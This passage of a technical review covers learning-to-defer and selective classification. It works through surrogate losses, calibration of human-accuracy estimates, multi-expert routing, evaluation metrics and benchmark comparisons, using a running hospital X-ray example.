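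Suppose the true class has a score of 1.0, the other class 0.2 and deferral 0.8. The loss is 0.82 if the human was wrong and 0.82 + 1.02 = 1.84 if the human was right. The second loss is higher because it adds a term for deferral, and the true class and deferral have to share the same total probability. This loss is lowest when each has half the total, and even then it is 1.39.

The direction in which the loss pushes each score matters more than the size of the loss. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this push. The push on an output's score is 1 if the loss rewards that output and 0 if not, minus the output's share of the total probability times the number of rewarded outputs.

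| Output | Score | Share | Push if the human was right | Push if the human was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 1.0 | 0.441 | Up 0.12 | Up 0.56 |
| Other class | 0.2 | 0.198 | Down 0.40 | Down 0.20 |
| Defer | 0.8 | 0.361 | Up 0.28 | Down 0.36 |

Training pushes the true class up much more strongly when the human was wrong, so the model learns most from the cases where it is most needed. If the human was right and the true class's share was already above one half, training would push that class down.

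Over many similar images, the pushes balance when each class has a share of P(y | x)/(1 + q) and deferral has q/(1 + q), where q is the human's chance of being right. All the shares have the same denominator, so deferral has the highest score exactly when q exceeds the probability of the most likely class, as the deferral rule requires. For X-ray D, the model has a 0.85 chance of being right and the radiologist has a 0.97 chance, so the shares are 0.43 for the more likely diagnosis, 0.08 for the other one and 0.49 for deferral.

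This makes the loss consistent, meaning that minimising it fully also gives the best possible decisions. It was the first consistent deferral loss for more than two classes. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) then studied a family of such losses. Any consistent loss for ordinary classification can be turned into one by treating deferral as one more class and rewarding it when the human was right.

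The consistency guarantee applies only with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Real training has neither, and later papers found several ways the loss fails under these conditions.

### Human accuracy above 100%

A hospital may want to know how reliable the radiologist is on a given image, not just where to send it. At the balance point, the deferral share divided by the sum of all the other shares equals q, so this ratio can serve as an estimate of the radiologist's reliability. With the scores above, it is 0.361/0.639, or 56%. But the deferral share can exceed one half, which puts the estimate above 100%. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert on CIFAR-10 who was right 75% of the time on half of the classes and guessed on the rest. The estimate was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images.

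Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with separate yes-or-no questions. Each class output estimates the probability that its class is the true one, and the deferral output estimates the probability that the human is right. The function 1/(1 + exp(−score)) converts each score to a value between 0 and 1. The calibration error of the human-accuracy estimate was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the softmax version with estimates capped at 100%. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer add up to 1. For example, two classes with scores of 1.0 and 0.2 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.55.

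Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the fault to symmetry, meaning that the loss treats deferral exactly like another class. The class probabilities must add up to 1, but the human's accuracy is a separate number that can be anything from 0 to 1. They proved that any symmetric loss built by this recipe has the problem, whether or not it uses a softmax. Their asymmetric softmax computes the class probabilities from the class scores alone. For the human's accuracy, it divides exp(deferral score) by the sum of the exponentials of all scores except the highest class score. This estimate never exceeds 1, and it is higher than every class probability exactly when deferral has the highest score.

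The next table applies all three methods to class scores of 1.0 and 0.2.

| Method | Model's chance of being right | Human's chance, deferral score 0.8 | Human's chance, deferral score 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.88 |
| One-vs-all | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Cao and colleagues also compared the methods on ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs that people had classified. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the error rate when the system may send at most 10% of the photographs to the human.

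| Method | Error | Coverage | Calibration error for human accuracy | Error with the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15.1 | 26.4 | 22.9 | 68.6 |
| One-vs-all | 14.2 | 21.6 | 11.6 | 71.1 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 12.6 | 39.5 | 8.1 | 57.8 |

The asymmetric softmax is best in every column, but the last column shows how much all three systems rely on the human. A system can have a low overall error rate even if its model would be nearly useless on a day with few radiologists.

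### Underfitting when consultation has a price

The experiments so far set the consultation cost, the penalty for asking the human, to zero. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that the softmax loss trains a worse model when this cost is a fixed amount k. Keeping all the loss's weights positive then requires a small weight of k on each wrong class. This is a form of label smoothing, which deliberately treats wrong labels as slightly right.

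The effect grows with the number of classes. Suppose the true answer is certain, the human gets it wrong, and k is 0.05. With L classes, the ideal share of the true class exceeds that of any other class by 1/(1 + kL). This gap is 0.91 with two classes, 0.17 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. The true class still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent, but a network trained on limited data easily confuses classes that are only 0.02 apart. The hospital's model has only two diagnoses, so it would hardly be affected. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula avoids the smoothing on examples the human got right, but it still underfits on those the human got wrong, where a good model would help most. The one-vs-all loss also underfits once it includes a consultation cost.

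Narasimhan and colleagues offer two fixes that keep the cost of deferring, k, out of the predictor's training. The simpler one trains the network with k = 0, estimates the model's and the human's chances of being right, and then applies the deferral rule with whatever k the hospital chooses, so engineers can change k without retraining. This needs good estimates of both chances, so they recommend a hybrid loss with an ordinary softmax for the classes and a yes-or-no output for the human. The other fix is a two-stage method that freezes the predictor and trains only the rejector.

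### Perfect pairs that training misses

Limited models cause a different problem. Suppose the hospital's model can only draw straight boundaries. One such boundary perfectly separates sick from healthy children, but none works for adults. The radiologist always diagnoses adults correctly, and another straight boundary separates them from children. A system that diagnoses the children itself and defers every adult would therefore make no mistakes. But the first term of the softmax loss rewards the correct diagnosis on adult images too. If most patients are adults, fitting their images moves the diagnostic boundary away from the one that works for children.

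Mozannar and Sontag foresaw this and added a weight α to the first term for examples that the human got right. In 200 trials on synthetic data with two groups, they compared their loss with a simpler method that fits the model and an estimate of the human's accuracy separately. With α = 0, their loss improved accuracy by an average of 6.4 points over the simpler method. With α = 1, the only consistent setting, it matched the simpler method.

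However, setting α to 0 can cause bad deferrals. Suppose the model is right on 97% of some group of images and the radiologist on 60%, whatever the true diagnosis. The model's answer earns a reward only when the radiologist is wrong, so its weight is 0.97 × 0.40 = 0.39. Deferral has a weight of 0.60, so the system defers even though the radiologist is far less accurate than the model.

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved that finding a good pair of straight boundaries is computationally hard, and showed that existing methods fail at it. They proposed an exact algorithm, which writes the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, and a new surrogate loss. Both outperformed earlier surrogates in their experiments. But the new loss is not convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution, and they left open when it can be minimised reliably.

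*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* has the same aim. Its simplest loss, as Montreuil and colleagues describe it, is 1 minus the combined share of all outputs that would have led to the right answer. With the scores used above and a human who was right, it is 1 − (0.441 + 0.361) = 0.198. A network can reduce this to zero by giving the whole share to deferral, so the adult images no longer have to influence the diagnostic boundary. The disadvantage is that, on any one example, the loss does not favor one acceptable output over another.

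### Training the rejector after the predictor

One-stage deferral trains the predictor and the rejector jointly. Two-stage deferral keeps the predictor and the experts fixed and learns only who gets which case. For the version with a frozen predictor, Narasimhan and colleagues use the loss

**(model's error) · log(1 + e<sup>−r</sup>) + (human's error + k) · log(1 + e<sup>r</sup>)**

where the system defers if r is above zero. The first term falls as r rises, so every error by the model pushes r up. Errors by the human and the consultation cost push it down. For images like D, with average errors of 0.15 and 0.03 and a k of 0.05, the best value is log(0.15/0.08) = 0.63, so the system defers.

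Mao and colleagues extended two-stage training to several experts in 2023. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* sets out a general form, in which the finished model can be one of the options. Each option j has a total cost c<sub>j</sub>, made up of its error and its fee, and C is a number that no cost exceeds. The rejector gives each option a share s<sub>j</sub>, and its loss is

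**Σ<sub>j</sub> (C − c<sub>j</sub>) · (−log s<sub>j</sub>)**

Options with a lower cost therefore get larger weights. For image D with C = 1.05, the average weights are 0.90 for the model and 0.97 for the radiologist, so their shares are 0.48 and 0.52.

The paper proves that if this surrogate loss is within u of its minimum, the true cost is within 2√(Cu) of its minimum. Minimizing the surrogate loss therefore also minimizes the true cost, but the bound is loose. To guarantee a cost within 0.01 of the minimum, the hospital would have to bring the surrogate loss within about 0.00002 of its minimum.

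As with other sequential training, the predictor cannot specialise. In the example with children and adults, a model already fitted to all patients would keep its compromise boundary whichever rejector was added. Any guarantee therefore compares the system only with the best system that uses the same predictor.

Engineers can also freeze the predictor and train the helper. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning to Help in Multi-Class Settings*, where a small model runs on a device that nobody can update and a larger model runs on a server. They train the server model and the rejector. In theory, training all three parts together has a trivial solution in which both models converge on the same ideal classifier and the server is unnecessary. In practice, the device's limited capacity rules out that solution.

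### How deferral methods fit the three placements

As with other rejectors, the placement depends on what the method uses when a new case arrives.

| Method | What decides in use | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Additional deferral output (Mozannar and Sontag, Verma and Nalisnick, Cao and colleagues) | The highest score from one network | Integrated |
| Comparing estimated confidences (Raghu and colleagues) | The model's confidence and an estimate of the human's accuracy | Dependent |
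| Choosing k after training (Narasimhan and colleagues) | The same comparison, minus the consultation cost | Dependent |
| Two-stage allocator (*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*) | The input only | Separate |

The two-stage allocator is separate from the predictor, even though its training data includes the predictor's errors. If the hospital replaces the predictor, it must also retrain the allocator, as with other separate rejectors trained on errors.

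For the dependent method, engineers train the model as usual, train a second model to predict whether the human is right, and compare the two confidences. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study a similar setup in which a small model passes cases to a larger one. Running the larger model to decide whether to defer would defeat the purpose, so they estimate the benefit of deferral from the small model's outputs. If those outputs are poor predictors of where the larger model will be right, the learned rule may do no better than a plain confidence threshold.

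Comparing confidences can also treat groups unequally, even if the human does not. Mozannar and Sontag tested this method on tweets with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on African-American English and on other tweets. They measured the gap between the two groups in the share of harmless tweets wrongly flagged as offensive or hateful. The gap was 0.23 for the model alone and 0.03 for the moderator, but 0.45 for the combined system. Their own loss did not do significantly better. A hospital would have to check error rates by group for the whole system, since checking the model and the radiologists separately would not reveal the disparity.

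### Where the human answers come from

All these methods need examples with both the true answer and a human's answer. Hospitals often have one without the other, and paying radiologists to read a whole training set is expensive.

To compute the losses, engineers need to know only whether the human was right, and they can estimate this for examples that lack a human answer. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 images with crowdworkers' answers and 50,000 without. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict human errors, used it to fill in predictions for the larger set, and trained the deferral network on both sets. The system was right on 96.3% of test images. Without the filled-in predictions, training on the large set first and then learning deferral from the small one gave 96.0%, and comparing the confidences of separately trained models gave 95.1%.

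These gains are small. The simulated crowdworker alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the best system still deferred 48% of the images. At 95.2% accuracy, 5,000 human answers contain only about 240 errors, which is not much data for learning where humans err.

Charusaie and colleagues instead reduce the cost through active learning, in which the algorithm selects the cases that a human answers. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling answers from many decision-makers, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. This gives more data, but a rejector trained on it learns about an average radiologist.

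*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (2025) treats missing answers as hidden variables and alternates between estimating them and refitting the system. A constraint in the estimation step controls how many cases go to the model and to each expert.

When several experts have limited workloads, the system can't assign each case independently of the others. Suppose two radiologists each have time for one more image. The first reads image E correctly 95% of the time and image F 90% of the time. For the second, the figures are 90% and 60%. The first is better on both images, but giving them E, where their accuracy is highest, leaves F to the second and yields 1.55 correct readings on average. The opposite assignment yields 1.80. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this kind of problem when some errors are also worse than others.

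Most of this research treats the expert's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) remark in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that the methods could apply equally well to a black-box API.

### Several experts

With several experts, the simplest approach is to give each one a deferral output and reward that output whenever the expert was right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) derives consistent softmax and one-vs-all losses of this kind. In theory, adding an expert can never make the best possible system worse, because the system can ignore that expert.

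Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that the model underfits as the number of experts grows, even when consulting them carries no penalty. The ideal share of each class is its probability divided by the sum of 1 and all the experts' accuracies. Suppose the probabilities of two diagnoses are 0.8 and 0.2. With one radiologist who is right 90% of the time, their shares are 0.42 and 0.11. With ten such radiologists, they are 0.08 and 0.02. The more likely diagnosis still has the larger share, but the difference between the two has shrunk from 0.32 to 0.06.

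For each example, Liu and colleagues' remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right. This replaces the sum of accuracies in the denominator with the probability that at least one expert is right, which cannot exceed 1. The next table shows system error rates, in percent, on ImageNet with simulated dog-breed experts.

| Number of experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
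|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| 12 | 46.4 | 41.5 | 57.7 | 42.5 |
| 20 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 66.6 | 42.3 |

The results with real human experts were less uniform. On the MiceBone dataset, going from two experts to eight raised the softmax version's error from 15.2% to 16.7% without PiCCE but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with PiCCE. On the Chaoyang dataset, the softmax version's error rose even with PiCCE, from 1.2% to 2.0%, though it rose to 3.4% without PiCCE.

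Montreuil and colleagues found that rewarding a single expert can make a small initial lead permanent. Suppose two radiologists are both right and have scores of 0.8 and 0.7, with the same class scores as before. PiCCE pushes the first radiologist's score up by 0.46 and the second's down by 0.49, so the first starts further ahead on the next similar image. A specialist who is right on a few rare conditions may never score high enough to be sent those cases.

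Their alternative uses an ordinary softmax to estimate the class probabilities and an independent yes-or-no output for each expert to estimate whether that expert is right. Experts no longer compete with one another or with the classes during training. For a single expert, the alternative has the same structure as the hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues recommended in 2022. It did better than the original softmax loss in all 36 matched comparisons on small pictures of clothing, but the original loss is a weak baseline because it is known to underfit as experts are added.

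### Experts who receive advice

An expert's accuracy also depends on the information the expert has. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* lets the system choose an expert and an additional source of information for that expert, such as a patient's history. The system makes this choice before seeing what the source contains, and each source has a fee.

Suppose a general radiologist errs on 20% of some kind of image, but on only 8% when given the patient's history as advice, and obtaining the history adds 0.05 to the loss. A specialist errs on 12% with or without the history, and consulting the specialist instead adds 0.03. Without the history, the specialist is the better choice, with a loss of 0.15 against 0.20. With the history, the general radiologist's loss falls to 0.13, the lowest of all the options. A system that chose the expert before the advice would pick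 the specialist and miss this option.

The obvious loss multiplies one term for the choice of expert by another for the choice of advice, and the paper proves that it can lead to wrong decisions. In one example, the first expert has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without advice. But with exponential losses, each expert's score depends on 2√(uv), where u and v are the penalties without and with advice. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. The system chooses the second expert, which has the lower value, because the first has a high penalty with advice, even though the best choice doesn't use advice.

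The proposed method can also use records that lack some of the advice. Its reference is one expert without advice, because every training record shows whether that expert was right. For each other combination of expert and source, it estimates the error rate separately for cases that the reference expert gets right and cases that the reference expert gets wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference expert errs on 20% of similar cases, the combination's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Records without the advice still help to estimate the reference expert's error rate.

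In experiments on checking factual claims and on acquiring sensitive data, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested when all the advice was available for training. The researchers measured this loss on the same development data they used to choose the reference expert, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

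## Which placement performs best in direct comparisons?

No placement is best in every comparison. When test data resembles the training data, a threshold on the highest class probability, the simplest dependent rejector, does about as well as most integrated designs, and an ensemble often does slightly better. Few tests include separate rejectors. The ranking of methods also depends on how researchers measure performance.

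### Measuring performance when curves cross

The simplest comparison fixes the coverage and compares the selective risks. But a system can be ahead at one coverage and behind at another. Suppose two systems each read ten X-rays and get two wrong. Ranked from most to least confident, System 1's errors are in first and tenth place, and System 2's are in fourth and fifth. Their selective risks are:

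| Coverage | 10% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 100% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 20% |
| System 2 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% | 29% | 22% | 20% |

The curves cross at 40% coverage. System 2 is better below that, while System 1 makes half as many errors between 50% and 90%.

Researchers usually compare systems over the whole range by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. It is 30% for System 1 and 19% for System 2, so System 2 does better on this measure. Nearly all of System 1's 30% comes from its most confident error, which is the only accepted case at 10% coverage, one of two at 20% and one of three at 30%. The error therefore raises the average most at 10% coverage, where few hospitals would use a model.

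Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all cases instead. This gives the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, such as the hospital's 24 in 1,000. Its average over the ten coverage levels is 11% for System 1 and 13% for System 2, which reverses the order. For a large number of cases, the new measure, called AUGRC, is

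**AUGRC = (1 − u) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²**

where a is the accuracy before any rejection and u is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Improving either a or u always improves AUGRC, which is not true of the older area. A model with 90% accuracy and a u of 0.90 scores 1.4%, while one with 94% accuracy and a u of only 0.85 scores 1.0%, so here the better classifier outweighs the better ranking.

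Traub and colleagues recalculated results for 13 confidence scores on six image datasets using a newer measure, and the three best scores changed on five of the datasets. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Deep Gamblers' reserve score came with higher accuracy and ranked predictions better than an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout still did better on the older area measure because of a handful of very confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

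Measuring only the ranking, with u, causes another problem. Each method is tested on its own classifier's errors, so a method can score higher by making its classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to spot. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that u and the area under the risk-coverage curve disagreed about ConfidNet, the learned error predictor. By u, ConfidNet beat the highest class probability with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its inventors had reported. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and by the area under the risk-coverage curve, the highest class probability with dropout did better on both datasets.

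A hospital that knows its coverage can ignore these averages and compare systems at that coverage. If errors on a rare class matter more, it also needs a loss other than the plain error count, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out.

### Better training or a better reject output?

The papers that introduced integrated models reported clear gains over a confidence threshold. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), for example, reports an error rate of 1.93% on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for a threshold on the highest class probability. But its classifier already had a lower error rate before rejecting anything (6.05% against 6.79%), and the figures for rival methods came from their original papers, so the gain could come from the reject output, the classifier or both.

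Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to separate these explanations, which is described in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024). Engineers train an integrated model as usual, then ignore its reject output and rank cases by the highest class probability. If the trained reject output were the source of the gain, this would make the system worse. Feng and colleagues found that it made the system better, at every coverage and on every dataset they tested. On this evidence, training with a reject option can produce a better classifier, but the highest class probability is a better guide than the reject output to when that classifier is wrong.

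Jaeger and colleagues' results mostly agree. They trained networks with the Deep Gamblers loss and ranked test images either by the reserve or by the highest class probability, averaged over 50 dropout runs. The class probabilities gave a lower average selective risk on five of six datasets. On wildlife photographs, the average risk was 5.5%, compared with 10.1% for the reserve. Dropout probably explains only part of this difference, since it lowered an ordinary network's average risk only from 6.2% to 5.3%. When both networks used dropout and the same score, the Deep Gamblers loss gave better results than ordinary training on four of the six datasets, which suggests that the loss sometimes improves the classifier.

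A fair comparison also needs class probabilities at full precision. When a network is very confident, a computer may round several different probabilities to exactly 1, which destroys their order. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of a vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10 at the usual 32-bit precision. Switching to 64-bit precision raised u from 0.86 to 0.95, a far larger gain than most new scores offer. Temperature scaling also reduces the rounding. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* notes that softmax scores are also sensitive to the overall scale of the logits, and proposes scores based on margins between the raw logits instead.

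### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Earlier studies had compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets, mainly of images. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets, at seven coverages from 70% to 99%. On each dataset, all methods used the same type of network, and they tuned each training loss separately. To average results across easy and hard tasks, they divided each error rate by that of always predicting the most common class. The table gives this relative error for tasks with more than two classes and for tasks with two.

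| Method | Several classes, 99% coverage | Several classes, 70% coverage | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average highest probability | 0.182 | 0.117 | 0.485 | 0.365 |
| One network, highest probability | 0.197 | 0.127 | 0.488 | 0.363 |
| Learned error score (REG) | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.544 | 0.529 |

The ensemble ranked first at every coverage, but each time it was in a top group of 8 to 14 methods with no statistically significant differences between them. It used ten networks, so it needed about ten times the computation of a single network, and it was hardly better on two-class tasks.

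Deep Gamblers did worst on two-class tasks, with a relative error of 0.615 at 99% coverage and 0.564 at 70%. At 99% coverage the system rejects almost nothing, so most of its disadvantage there must come from the classifier. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the best methods at one or more coverages. With the highest class probability in place of its selection output, it was no longer significantly worse, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding. The same replacement did not help a version of SelectiveNet whose loss includes an extra entropy term.

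REG is the closest method in the benchmark to a separate rejector, because it learns to predict the classifier's loss from the input. On problems with several classes, rejecting 30% of cases left its relative error unchanged, which is roughly what rejecting at random would do. But REG trains the classifier on only half the training data and uses the other half to learn to predict the loss, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of placement.

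The methods differed more in which cases they rejected. On seven two-class datasets where the rarer class made up at most a quarter of cases, most methods rejected that class disproportionately often. At 70% coverage, the rarer class's share of accepted cases was 0.375 times its overall share with SelectiveNet and 0.413 times with Deep Gamblers. If 20% of the hospital's patients had pneumonia, a factor of 0.375 would leave about 52 pneumonia cases among 700 accepted images and about 148 among 300 rejected ones. Pugnana and colleagues warn that people may then start to treat a rejection as evidence for the rarer class. Two methods designed to preserve the ranking between the two classes avoided the imbalance.

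They also used Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to find the highest coverage that met a target error rate. When the target was a tenth of the error rate from always predicting the most common class, the ensemble accepted 48% of cases, and its average error rate was about a third of the target. REG's average error rate was almost three times the target. A likely reason is that the algorithm can return an error limit above the target when a score ranks cases too poorly to meet the target.

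These results cover networks trained from scratch on at most about 300,000 examples, with one type of network and one train-test split per dataset. They don't show how the methods compare on text or audio, or with large pretrained models. Researchers also continue to propose new losses, such as the one in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026).

### Different winners under different shifts

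Jaeger and colleagues tested the same confidence scores on familiar images and on several kinds of changed images. The next table shows the average selective risk, in percent, for ordinary convolutional networks. The changed wildlife photographs come from new camera locations, and the changed tissue slides come from a hospital that supplied no training images.

| Score | Wildlife, familiar | Wildlife, new locations | Tissue, familiar | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
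|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 6.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 0.56 | 9.3 |
| The same, with dropout | 5.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 0.52 | 8.1 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 14.4 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 0.53 | 8.9 |
| Deep Gamblers' reserve | 10.1 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 21.8 | 0.54 | 8.9 |

On tissue slides, the reserve has the lowest risk for familiar hospitals and the highest for the new one. ConfidNet does well on the slides, but on familiar wildlife photographs its risk is more than twice that of the highest class probability. No method from the literature beat the highest class probability, with or without dropout, across the whole range. Small differences in this table may depend on the measure, since Traub and colleagues found that their measure changes rankings under shift too. Results on the tissue slides also varied a lot between training runs.

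Jaeger and colleagues also tested a score based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. It resembles a novelty filter but uses the classifier's own features, so it is a dependent rejector. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, its average risk was 21.9% on a test that mixed in photographs from CIFAR-10's classes, against 23.8% for the highest class probability. But unusual images are not necessarily ones that the classifier gets wrong, and the distance score did worse than the highest class probability on corrupted images (8.3% against 6.9%) and on familiar classes with unfamiliar subtypes (15.8% against 7.0%).

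Pugnana and colleagues used a more extreme test, with images made of random pixels, all of which a rejector should reject. No method rejected all of them on every dataset. On average across image datasets and coverage settings, an ensemble that measured confidence by entropy accepted 22% of them, and one that used the highest class probability accepted 35%. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of them. An outlier detector on the pixels would probably have caught these images easily, but the benchmark did not include one.

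### When joint training should win

Theory explains part of this mixed record, although it concerns the order of training and not placement itself. Charusaie and colleagues studied the largest difference in error that can arise between joint and sequential training for deferral. Let d<sub>h</sub> and d<sub>r</sub> be the VC dimensions of the available predictors and rejectors. The VC dimension measures flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the models can divide into two classes in every possible way. With unlimited data, two classes and the best choice of model types with these dimensions, the worst-case difference is

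**at least 1/(d<sub>h</sub> + 1) and at most d<sub>r</sub>/d<sub>h</sub>**

For example, suppose three types of image are about equally common, and the predictor can be right on any two but not all three. The radiologist reads only the third type correctly. Joint training can choose a predictor that is right on the first two types and defer the third, which leaves no errors. If the first type is slightly rarer, training the predictor alone may produce one that is right on the second and third types instead. The radiologist also misreads the first type, so about a third of all cases end in an error, whatever rejector the hospital adds. With d<sub>h</sub> = 2, this matches the lower limit of 1/3.

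The possible loss from sequential training shrinks as the predictor becomes more flexible relative to the rejector. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest, Charusaie and colleagues found that joint training's advantage fell as they enlarged the classifier. Sequential training is suboptimal only for some data and models, although the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes it as suboptimal without that qualification. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that sequential and joint training can perform equally well if the predictor trained alone happens to be the one that joint training would have chosen.

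Sequential training also has an advantage when human answers are scarce, because it can fit the predictor to every labelled image and needs human answers only to train the rejector. Standard joint training needs human answers for every training image. In Charusaie and colleagues' experiment, sequential training performed better when most images lacked human answers. Training the joint model first on the images without human answers reduced the difference but did not remove it when human answers were few.

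### When the predictor can ignore rejection

In *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked when a predictor can be trained on all the data as if no case would ever be rejected. They studied regression, where the prediction is a quantity, such as the number of days a patient will stay in hospital. The loss is the squared error if the predictor answers and c if the case is rejected.

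For patients with the same x, the expected squared error is the variance of their stays plus the squared difference between the prediction and their average stay. The best prediction is therefore the average, whether or not the system rejects other patients. Given that prediction, the best rejector rejects every case whose variance exceeds c. If the available predictors include one that gives the right average everywhere, ordinary training with enough data will find it, and joint training won't improve the result.

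Joint training can even get stuck. Suppose c is 4 and one group of patients always stays ten days, but the predictor initially predicts four. The squared error is 36, so the rejector withholds the whole group. The predictor then gets no feedback on these patients and never learns to predict ten, which would reduce the loss from 4 to 0. Neither part can improve the result alone, although changing both would. SelectiveNet's auxiliary output counters this by training the shared layers on all cases.

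When no available predictor is exactly right, Li and colleagues prove that

**extra cost ≤ prediction error + calibration error**

Prediction error is the average squared distance from the ideal prediction. Calibration error is the average mistake in estimating the predictor's expected loss on each case. If these errors are 0.5 and 0.3, the system's cost exceeds the minimum by at most 0.8.

For classification, joint training can help when the classifier is too simple, as in the earlier example of the moving boundary. Li and colleagues show that, with enough data, joint training does not improve results if the available classifiers include the best possible one. Modern neural networks are flexible enough to approximately meet this condition in many tasks, though they can still be wrong on some inputs when training data is limited.

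Li and colleagues also compared the two approaches on standard datasets. The next table gives the mean squared error on accepted cases when the system could reject about 30% of cases. The "same selection output" is the one SelectiveNet uses, but trained after the predictor instead of with it.

| Dataset | SelectiveNet, trained jointly | Same selection output, trained afterwards | Linear loss predictor, trained afterwards |
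|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 45.2 | 35.9 | 33.4 |
| Aerofoil noise | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 12.1 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| Building energy | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.25 |

They conclude that SelectiveNet's success comes from its architecture and features, not from joint training. The table only partly supports this. The first two columns use the same kind of rejector, and joint training has the lower error on three of the four datasets, although the differences are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. The large gain on the Parkinson's data comes from using a different rejector. Implementation also matters a lot, since Geifman and El-Yaniv had reported an error of 30.5 for SelectiveNet on the concrete data with only 20% of cases rejected.

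### Two rejectors in sequence

Novelty scores and confidence scores are good at different things, so a hospital could use both, with a separate novelty filter before the predictor and a confidence threshold after it. The filter could catch image C, from the unfamiliar scanner, and the threshold could catch the ambiguous image B. None of the benchmarks above tests this combination, but a calculation shows what it would have to achieve.

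Suppose radiologists can read 2,000 of 10,000 X-rays. The filter described earlier rejects 575 of them, of which 80 are novel, so the confidence threshold can reject only another 1,425. Without the filter, it could reject 2,000. If the model errs on half of the novel images and 3% of the ordinary ones that the filter rejects, the filter prevents about 55 errors. But the model now has to answer 575 doubtful images that would otherwise have gone to a radiologist. At a 10% risk of error, this adds about 57 errors, so the filter brings no benefit. If 5% of all X-rays were novel instead of 1%, it would prevent about 214 errors and add about 88. (This ignores images that both rejectors would have rejected.)

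The hospital also has to set the confidence threshold on images that pass the filter. If it sets the two thresholds separately, so that the filter rejects 5% of ordinary images and the confidence threshold rejects 20%, total coverage could be anywhere from 75% to 80%, depending on how many images both reject. An error guarantee for the confidence threshold also requires labelled images that have passed the filter.

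Engineers can also combine integrated and dependent rejectors. Feng and colleagues proposed training a network with a reject option, then ranking cases by its class probabilities. This keeps any benefit the training has for the classifier and lets engineers change the threshold later.

The next table compares the three placements on practical grounds, using Hendrickx and colleagues' account of their strengths and the evidence above.

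| | Separate | Dependent | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of rejection | Mainly novelty; ambiguity if trained on the predictor's errors | Mainly ambiguity; some novelty with distance scores or ensembles | Mainly ambiguity; novelty with unusual training examples or a closed boundary around each class |
| Data needed | Training inputs, usually without labels; labelled errors to detect ambiguity | Labelled held-out cases to check the error rate; human answers as well for deferral | A full labelled training set; human answers as well for deferral |
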